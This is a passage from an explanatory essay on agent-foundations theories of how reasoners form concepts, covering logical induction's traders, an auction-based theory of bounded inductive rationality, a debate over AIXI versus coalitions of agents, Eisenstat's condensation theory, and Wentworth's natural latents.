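Ngo suggests letting traders influence which new traders join the market, or give the new traders money. He also suggests letting traders invest in one another. A trader could then represent a higher-level concept by combining other traders' concepts, without programming those concepts again.

This last suggestion is the most relevant to how a reasoner could form concepts, because investment would let traders reuse the groupings in each other's programs, which they can't do when they see only prices. However, Ngo doesn't define how such investments would work or prove anything about them, and he isn't sure which of his changes matter and which are details that the original theory was right to leave out.

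### Whether wealth measures truth

One trader's gain in wealth may require another's loss, but a theory can become more accurate without making others less accurate. Suppose a rich trader with a nearly true model divides its money equally among 100 slightly different versions of itself. Each version's model is still nearly true, but each has only a hundredth of the wealth. Counting similar traders as a group doesn't solve the problem, because the groups also compete for wealth.

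A trader's wealth also depends on how it disagrees with the market. A trader that copies accurate market prices earns nothing, while one that knows about only one subject can become rich if the market is wrong about it. Even a theory that predicts reliably can be false. As another commenter pointed out, astronomers could make Ptolemy's system as accurate as they liked by adding more circles to the planets' orbits, though no such circles exist.

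Ngo approaches the problem by asking what a degree of truth is for. It could determine how far to trust a model compared with habit, tradition or intuition. When our best theory of something is poor, we may do better to rely on practices that have worked before, even if we don't know why they work. When a theory is very close to the truth, we can act on it even when doing so seems strange. Two good theories can both deserve this kind of trust, so theories compete less with each other. But Ngo doesn't know how to draw a precise line between traders that use models and traders that don't.

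A more technical objection in the comments is that a trader's wealth in the 2016 construction means very little. TradingFirm works with any computable list of the traders, so the proof doesn't depend on which trader gets which share of the budget. LIA also never excludes a trader completely for losing money, since Budgeter may stop one copy from trading while copies with larger budgets continue.

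This is right about the starting budgets, but the starting weights in Solomonoff's mixture also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and they still come to reflect how well each hypothesis predicts. The more serious problem is that a trader's profits depend on how much it bets. Two traders with the same excellent model can end up with very different wealth if one always places tiny orders. A trader's net worth can also differ between possible worlds until the deductive process settles its bets, so there may be no single figure to interpret. The logical induction criterion concerns traders' net worth, but it doesn't give them budgets or compare their wealth.

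### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

The same commenter thought that wealth had a clearer meaning in a related theory. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

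- In the long run, its estimates are no higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards from these tests must fall further and further behind the promises, without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction for each decision.

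1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose in each round the agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to some binary digit of pi that is too far out to compute. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.9. If about half the digits are 1, the hypothesis loses about 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction with a bid of 0.9. Once its wealth falls to 0.3, it can bid only 0.3, so it loses the auction to a hypothesis that promises the certain 0.6.

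Any agent that meets the two conditions must behave this way. One hypothesis recommends the certain 0.6 and predicts exactly that reward. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is never below 0.6. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must also be at least 0.6, which it can't achieve by betting often on digits it can't predict.

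Hypotheses that run out of money are disqualified from the auction, as the commenter described, but only temporarily, because they keep receiving an allowance. The total allowance in each round shrinks towards zero, yet each hypothesis's allowances eventually add up to more than any fixed amount. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(t × i<sup>2</sup>) in round t. If they win no auctions, the third hypothesis needs about 4,500 rounds to save 1, enough for any bid, and the tenth needs more than 10<sup>43</sup>. In practice, a good hypothesis far down the list may never get a fair test, much like a late trader in LIA.

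The auction takes much less computation than LIA, because it only compares bids and doesn't search for prices that satisfy every trader. It needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. It can't use as little time as they do, for the same reason that Putnam's diagonal argument works. If it did, some hypothesis could compute which option the agent was about to take and promise a reward of 1 for a different one, so that hypothesis would never be tested.

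The theory also handles the choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, where an agent that relies on a logical inductor can get stuck taking the $5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and predicts its exact value is never wrong, so the agent can't reject it forever. The commenter, though, saw some merit in the inductor's behaviour, as a sign that logical inductors can be strongly biased in the way real reasoners are.

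Wealth has a more definite role in this auction, but it still isn't a degree of truth. A hypothesis whose promises are exactly right pays as much as it receives, so it gains only its allowance. A hypothesis that promises too little can gain wealth when it wins, so high wealth isn't a sign of accuracy. Low wealth can mean that a hypothesis has made promises it couldn't keep, but an accurate hypothesis far down the list also has little, because it starts with nothing and its allowance is tiny. The hypotheses also recommend actions and need not describe the world. Like the traders, they come from a list that exists from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could guarantee coherent beliefs like a logical inductor's.

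### Whether ideal agents can learn new concepts

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It is uncomputable, but its supporters regard it as a standard for judging real agents. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, argues that AIXI theory should be a central framework for research on agents, and that researchers should turn the informal complaints about AIXI into precise results within the theory, where many of the problems may be solvable.

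Ngo prefers to think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own way of describing the world. The researcher Cole Wyeth heard him defend this idea at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote a reply. Wyeth understood Ngo to mean that agents need such parts to handle difficult subjects in which they must invent concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding them.

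Wyeth objected that if every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end. Ngo answered that it ends with agents whose tasks are so simple that they hardly need new concepts. Such an agent might only have to pick up a cup within the next second, scoring 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He was willing to describe it as maximising a score, as AIXI does, but within a very narrow scope.

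Wyeth also gave examples of capable agents that are not coalitions. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation of AIXI, has learned a variety of games from scratch. These examples refute the claim that every useful agent is a coalition. They are weaker evidence about the invention of concepts, because both systems could use only the kinds of pattern that their programmers had chosen in advance.

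Wyeth also used the Portuguese man o' war as evidence. It is a colony of small organisms that work together so closely that it looks and behaves like a single animal, and Wyeth expects the parts of any highly successful agent to lose their independence in the same way. He also argued that the best game-playing systems are not collections of separate agents, and that "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few specialised parts of a network, are not worthwhile. The last point is doubtful, since many large language models use this design. But the "experts" are parts of one network with one training objective, so the design's success doesn't support Ngo's coalitions either.

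They disagreed about whether a coalition would be stable. Wyeth suggested that its members might choose a leader at random and let the leader pursue its own goals. Ngo replied that they could usually all do better by compromising. For example, if two members each value their own plan at 1, the other's plan at 0 and a compromise at 0.8, a random choice of leader is worth only 0.5 to each.

Ngo thinks the main advantage of a coalition is that its members can disagree without sharing a vocabulary. One part of an agent may produce a clever plan while another has a strong sense that such plans fail but can't identify a mistake in the plan's own terms. An agent that forces everything into one framework may lose this warning. Stockfish, a chess program, can ignore ordinary chess intuition because it calculates so far ahead. Ngo thinks AIXI will become a useful model only for agents that can plan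 in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he considers well beyond superintelligence.

Wyeth then asked whether coalitions were just a way to approximate an agent with beliefs and goals. If so, he found the idea plausible. Ngo disagreed, arguing that nobody knows what it would mean for a realistic agent to approximate an agent with beliefs and goals, because such agents "as we currently characterize them can't learn new concepts".

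Ngo's claim is correct in the sense that a standard Bayesian agent only changes the weights of hypotheses it already has. AIXI doesn't need to add any, because its mixture contains every computable hypothesis from the beginning. A concept that is new to a person corresponds to programs already in that mixture. The claim therefore shows that AIXI leaves out the problem people face when they have to think of an idea for the first time, but not that AIXI would perform badly. The same complaint applies to a logical inductor, which has a fixed language and a fixed list of traders.

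Some philosophers have tried to extend Bayesian reasoning to new theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student who starts a course on general relativity. The first thing she learns about the theory is that it explains Mercury's orbit, and she becomes less confident in Newton's theory. She can't have reached this view by ordinary conditioning, because she had no earlier credence about what general relativity implied. One proposed rule is that the old theories' credences should stay in the same ratio when a new theory is added. If two old theories have credences in the ratio 1 to 2 and the new one is given a weight of 3, the ratio becomes 1 to 2 to 3, and the first theory's credence falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The rule doesn't determine how much weight the new theory should get or explain how anyone thought of it.

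Wyeth later partly changed his mind. He became increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence, and thought it might not be the best foundation for studying agents. One reason was that he had become less confident that an agent inside the universe can ever have the true hypothesis among those it considers. He credited conversations with Ngo and Demski and his reading of Sterkenburg's thesis.

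Another was that a universal mixture seems impossible to construct once running time is limited, a point he credited to the mathematician Vladimir Vovk. Putnam's argument shows the difficulty, because a polynomial-time program can generate the sequence that defeats a polynomial-time predictor. A fast predictor therefore can't match every fast hypothesis the way Solomonoff's mixture matches every computable one.

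Wyeth now sees Bayesian learning, when none of its hypotheses is true, as one of several methods for combining the advice of imperfect experts. He sees advantages in methods whose experts can stay silent on some questions, and describes logical induction as an extreme case. He still supports the Bayesian approach when someone can list a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and he remains unconvinced that coalitions are the right alternative.

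## Condensation, a theory in which "perfect" has a technical meaning

In a 2025 paper, *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, Sam Eisenstat proposed a measure of how well a reasoner organises what it knows, which logical induction and AIXI both lack. He compares ways of dividing information into parts by how much a person has to look up to answer a question, and treats the parts of a good division as concepts.

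### Storing everything and looking up a little

The theory changes the problem of recording data as briefly as possible, which Claude Shannon solved in 1948. An event with probability p carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average of this quantity over X's possible values. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits than the entropy on average, and that good codes come close.

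The codes that come closest tend to mix everything together. Demski (2026) illustrates this in *Condensation and relevance* with a weather record. If sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common, each day carries about 1.585 bits of information. Writing 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain takes an average of 1.67 bits a day. Five days have 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible sequences, so a code can pack all five into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits a day, and longer blocks can do better still. But then no bit encodes Wednesday alone, so anyone who wants only Wednesday's weather has to decode the whole block.

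Eisenstat asks how to store data when people will want only some of it and nobody knows which part. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, a review of the theory, compares this to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The information needed to answer them is in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, then works out the answers. It doesn't matter how much the clerk has to think. The problem is to divide the information among notebooks so that the clerk has little text to fetch, whatever the visitor asks.

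### Two scores

In the theory, the questions are random variables X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on, with a known joint probability distribution. Eisenstat calls them the given variables and calls the whole collection a random variable model.

A latent variable model adds latent variables, which correspond to the notebooks. Each has a list of the given variables it contributes to, and Y<sub>J</sub> is the latent variable whose list is J. The only requirement is that the latent variables contributing to each given variable together determine it.

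For a set of questions A, the simple score is the sum of the entropies H(Y<sub>J</sub>) over every latent whose list includes at least one question in A. This sum is too high, because a clerk who fetches Y<sub>J</sub> also fetches every notebook with all the same tags and more, and can use those to read Y<sub>J</sub>. A notebook on fluid mechanics can be shorter if one on differential equations always comes with it. The conditioned score therefore replaces H(Y<sub>J</sub>) with the average information that Y<sub>J</sub> adds for someone who already knows all the latents above it, meaning those whose lists contain all of J and at least one more question.

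Neither score can be lower than H(X<sub>A</sub>), the joint entropy of the answers, because the notebooks in the pile determine the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals H(X<sub>A</sub>) for every set of questions A. It is *simply perfect* if its simple score also equals H(X<sub>A</sub>) for every A.

Suppose a restaurant tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between its summer and winter menus. Each menu lists two soups, two main courses and two desserts, and no dish is on both menus. The cook tosses another coin for each course to choose between the two dishes. Each course is then one of four equally likely dishes, so it carries 2 bits of information. Two courses together carry 3 bits, because both depend on the season, and all three carry 4.

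| Way of storing the day's menu | Cost of one course | Cost of two | Cost of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| One notebook for each course, naming the dish | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| One notebook containing everything | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| The season in one notebook, and each course's coin toss in its own | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |

The first method repeats the season in every notebook, and the second makes the clerk fetch dishes that nobody asked about. The third is simply perfect. The tags matter as much as the contents. If the season notebook has no tag for soup, the soup notebook has to contain the dish's full name, and a visitor who asks about the soup and the main course needs 4 bits instead of 3.

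A fourth method keeps the season notebook but names each dish in full in the other notebooks. Its simple score for one course is 1 + 2 = 3 bits. But someone who knows the season learns only 1 more bit from the name of the dish, so the conditioned score is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. This method is perfect but not simply perfect.

A perfect condensation has the lowest possible cost for every set of questions at once, so whoever designs the notebooks doesn't need to know which questions are likely to be asked.

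### When a perfect condensation exists

A latent variable model is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two further conditions.

1. Each given variable, on its own, determines every latent that contributes to it.
2. Given the latents above Y<sub>J</sub>, Y<sub>J</sub> is independent of all the others, except those whose lists are part of J.

The first condition comes from visitors who ask a single question. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with that question, and the answer must determine everything in the pile, or the pile will contain more information than the answer. In the restaurant, anyone who hears that today's soup is a particular winter soup can work out both the season and the result of the soup toss. The second condition comes from visitors who ask every question, and it ensures that the clerk never reads the same information twice.

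Many sets of variables have no perfect condensation. Take two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but any two determine the third, so all three together carry only 2 bits. By the first condition, a latent that contributed to two of them would be computable from either one. Since the two are independent, the latent would have to be constant, and therefore useless. That leaves a separate notebook for each variable, so answering all three questions requires reading 3 bits instead of 2. Putting everything in one 2-bit notebook reduces that to 2 bits, but then answering any single question requires reading 2 bits instead of 1.

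Demski notes that such cases can rule out even a roughly perfect condensation, which is an important limit on the theory. Good codes can nearly reach Shannon's bound for any data, but the lowest scores in condensation may be far out of reach.

### Why two good condensations have matching parts

If two people each condense the same variables perfectly, their concepts must correspond, though not always notebook by notebook. In the restaurant, one person might record the season and the coin tosses, while the other records the season and the full names of the dishes. The soup toss alone doesn't determine the name of the soup, but the toss and the season together do. In general, each latent in one system can be computed from the corresponding latent in the other system and the latents above it.

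To prove this, let Y be one of Ann's latents that contributes to all three courses, and suppose Ben has condensed the same menu perfectly but differently.

1. The soup determines Y, because Ann's condensation is perfect. Ben's notebooks tagged "soup" determine the soup, so they determine Y.
2. Ben's notebooks tagged "main course" determine Y for the same reason.
3. These two piles are independent apart from the notebooks they share, because Ben's condensation is perfect. Since each pile determines Y, the shared notebooks must determine it.
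4. Repeating the argument with dessert leaves only the notebooks that have all three tags.

Real data rarely allow perfection, so Eisenstat's main result, Theorem 6.8 of his paper, tracks what happens to this argument when each step is only roughly true. He calls it the objectivity theorem. Take any two latent variable models over the same given variables, and let Y be a latent in the first. Choose some groups of given variables B<sub>1</sub>, ..., B<sub>m</sub>, and let U be the collection of latents in the second model that contribute to at least one variable in every group. In outline, the theorem is that

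H(Y given U) ≤ H(Y given B<sub>1</sub>) + ... + H(Y given B<sub>m</sub>) + M.

The left side is how uncertain someone who knew U would still be about Y. Each of the first m terms on the right is how uncertain someone who knew only the answers in one group would be about Y. M measures how far the second model's latents depart from the independence used in step 3. In the perfect case, with one course in each group, every term on the right is zero.

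The theorem holds for any two models, good or bad, but it is informative only when the right side is small. A group that lies wholly outside a latent's list keeps that latent out of U, so well-chosen groups leave little in U except the second model's counterpart of Y and the latents above it. But each group must also be large enough to determine Y, which can conflict with keeping other latents out of U.

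### Almost perfect condensation

Suppose a coin's bias is unknown: it is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If the given variables are its tosses, the natural latent to posit is the bias, but no single toss reveals it, so the first condition for perfection fails.

| | 1 toss | 2 tosses | 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 1.00 bits | 1.68 bits | 5.69 bits |
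| Each toss stored separately | 1.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 10.00 bits |
| Bias in a shared notebook (conditioned score) | 1.47 bits | 1.94 bits | 5.69 bits |

The excess in the last row is always the uncertainty that remains about the bias after seeing the tosses. After ten tosses it is about 0.003 bits. The bias is the right concept for someone who will ask about many tosses, so a standard that rejects it is too strict.

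The coin also illustrates a feature that logical induction lacks, namely latents that the given variables don't determine. In a perfect condensation, the given variables determine every latent, so the latents are only new combinations of existing information. But no finite number of tosses determines the coin's bias with certainty. Eisenstat allows such latents, which belong to a larger probability space than the given variables, and Demski interprets them as new concepts that nobody could define in terms of the old ones.

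In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat defines "almost perfect" condensation with three conditions.

- Size: the number of latents stays within a set limit, since the errors in the objectivity theorem add up.
- Reconstruction: anyone who knows enough of the given variables on a latent's list can work out the latent with little remaining uncertainty.
- Markov: any two collections of latents that include everything above their members are nearly independent, given the latents they have in common.

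The main change is in the reconstruction condition, which requires a latent to be recoverable from enough of the given variables, whereas perfection requires it to be recoverable from any one of them. Eisenstat's example uses dice drawn from a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice, and the latents are the dice's biases and whatever is peculiar to each roll. With 20 dice and 100 throws of every pair, each die affects 1,900 sums. One sum reveals very little about either die, but a large sample of those sums can reveal a lot about the die they have in common.

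This example also meets a fourth condition, which Eisenstat calls "well separated". The lists of any two latents must differ by more than a set number of given variables, with an exception for latents that have only one variable on their list. Each of the 20 dice appears in 1,900 sums, and any two dice share only 100 of them. The condition excludes models in which two dice always appear together, because the sums might not show which of the two was loaded.

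How closely two almost perfect condensations match depends on this separation:

- If both are well separated, their latents correspond one to one, and each latent nearly determines its partner.
- If only one is, the latents of the other fall into groups, and each group corresponds to one latent of the well-separated model.
- If neither is, each latent in one model is still nearly determined by a small set of latents in the other.

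A one-to-one match also requires a rule against empty notebooks, since adding one changes the number of latents without affecting any cost.

In the survey, Eisenstat describes these results informally, without full proofs, and calls for less artificial examples. By September 2026, Eisenstat had announced a proof of a more general statement in the talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026). It says that two latent variable models of this kind match approximately under natural information-theoretic assumptions.

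Ordinary scenes may not meet the conditions. Someone describing a picture of a tree might use one latent for the tree's position and others for its branches. If a branch takes up much of the tree, an observer may need to see it to judge the tree's shape, but a well-separated model needs the tree's latent to be recoverable without that branch. The same threshold sets how much evidence reveals a latent and how different two latents must be, so the theory works best when large and small features differ greatly in scale.

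A random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random each minute, has features of every size. Suppose one person summarises the walk by the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on, while a second person chooses different times. Both summaries meet the independence condition exactly, but the position at minute 500 in the first has no single counterpart in the second. The second person's records from shortly before and after minute 500 narrow that position down to a few values, so each latent in one summary corresponds to a few latents in the other. Eisenstat thinks some data may allow only this weaker agreement. If so, "the concepts in the data" are less definite than the perfect case suggests, even for people who organise the data equally well.

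### Strings in place of probabilities

Algorithmic condensation, which Eisenstat also calls Kolmogorov condensation, uses no probability distribution. The given variables become particular strings of bits, such as the actual answers at the information desk, and the latents become the strings written in the notebooks. A single program must be able to read the notebooks and print the answers. The theory replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints a string.

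Eisenstat made this version one of the two central directions of his 2026 programme, and the conditions for almost perfect condensation carry over to it. Proof sketches from the same year work much as before, except that some steps add an error roughly proportional to the logarithm of the strings' lengths, which is small relative to the length of long strings. This version lets the theory apply to a single body of data, such as a table of many measurements on many different people, without treating it as a random draw from a probability distribution.

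This version has trouble with the biased coin. Writing down one toss takes a whole bit, even if heads has a probability of 0.99999, so a notebook containing the bias saves no bits. One remedy is to make each given string a long run of tosses. *Condensation and relevance* suggests another, which is to count each symbol as a number of bits that depends on its probability. Heads would then count as about 0.00001 bits and tails as about 16.6. Demski has not fully settled how this version should work.

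### Natural latents

Wentworth's research on latent variables has a similar aim. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two Bayesians, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. Two conditions guarantee it:

- Mediation: the observations are independent of one another, given the latent.
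- Redundancy: each observation on its own determines the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The restaurant's season is an example, since it can be inferred from any dish and the courses have nothing else in common. According to Wentworth and Lorell, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because widely separated parts of the gas share it and are otherwise independent.

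The guarantee follows from the same reasoning as step 3 above. Bob's latent also has to account for why the observations are related, so it meets the mediation condition, which means that all information two observations share must pass through it. Since each observation determines Alice's latent, Bob's latent must determine it too.

No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either observation as his latent, and each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

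These theorems tolerate small errors, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the two results differ only about 2% of the time. Either batch therefore almost determines the majority result, and the theorem implies that the bias almost determines it too.

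A natural latent always yields a perfect condensation. One notebook holds the latent, and each of the others holds one observation, as in the method that recorded the season and the full names of the dishes. Condensation also covers cases with several overlapping concepts. Suppose the soup and the main course both depended on which vegetables arrived that morning, and the dessert did not. No natural latent would exist for the three courses together, because the dessert would not reveal the vegetables, and the season alone would not explain everything the soup and main course have in common. Condensation can record the vegetables in another notebook, tagged with those two courses.

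According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to describe what different agents have in common. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since there is a correct set of latents whenever its conditions hold. That seems right, although the set is correct only relative to the given variables. For two coin tosses alone, a pair of one-bit notebooks is a perfect condensation. If we add a third variable for whether the tosses match, no perfect condensation exists, even though the coins are the same.

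### What a reasoner with limited time could do with it

Condensation defines what makes one way of organising information better than another, but it assumes the probability distribution is known. A reasoner that doesn't yet know how its observations are related can't calculate the entropies. A reasoner that does know still has to search for good latents, and with 50 questions there are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible sets of tags. Eisenstat's theorems compare finished systems of latents but don't provide a method for finding them.

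The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, as Demski notes, and this affects mathematical concepts most. Under coherent probabilities, each possible answer to "is 87,653 prime?" has a probability of 0 or 1, so the entropy is 0. Any collection of such questions has a perfect condensation with no notebooks. The concept PRIME NUMBER therefore saves no space, however useful it is to someone who has to do the divisions. The algorithmic version does better, because it can store a short test for primes that answers every such question. But it measures only the length of the test, so a test that took a trillion years would be as good as a fast one of the same length. The shortest lengths are also uncomputable, as they are in the Occam bound.

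Another weakness is the rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. If the clerk could choose notebooks after hearing all the questions, the restaurant could keep a separate notebook for each of the seven combinations of courses. The clerk would still read 2, 3 or 4 bits to find an answer, and nobody would need the concept of a season. But the seven notebooks would contain 19 bits in total, compared with 4 for the perfect condensation. Demski suggests that a better theory might count both storage and retrieval. That would suit people and computers, which have limited memory, but nobody has shown that the agreement between different reasoners would still hold.

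Condensation doesn't help with Goodman's puzzle about "grue" either. If a given variable records the colour of one emerald, renaming its values from "green" and "blue" to "grue" and "bleen" leaves every entropy the same.

Demski and Eisenstat have both worked on questions about logical induction, but Demski's two essays and Eisenstat's survey don't connect it with condensation, and there seems to be no published theory that combines them. Eisenstat's bounds might not hold if a logical inductor's credences were used as the distribution, because the bounds assume coherent probabilities and the credences are guaranteed to be coherent only in the limit. In the limit, the inductor is certain of the answer to every question that the axioms settle, so those answers have zero entropy and leave nothing to condense. A theory of how a limited reasoner forms mathematical concepts would need a measure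 of information that still works while the reasoner is unsure of things it could prove in principle.
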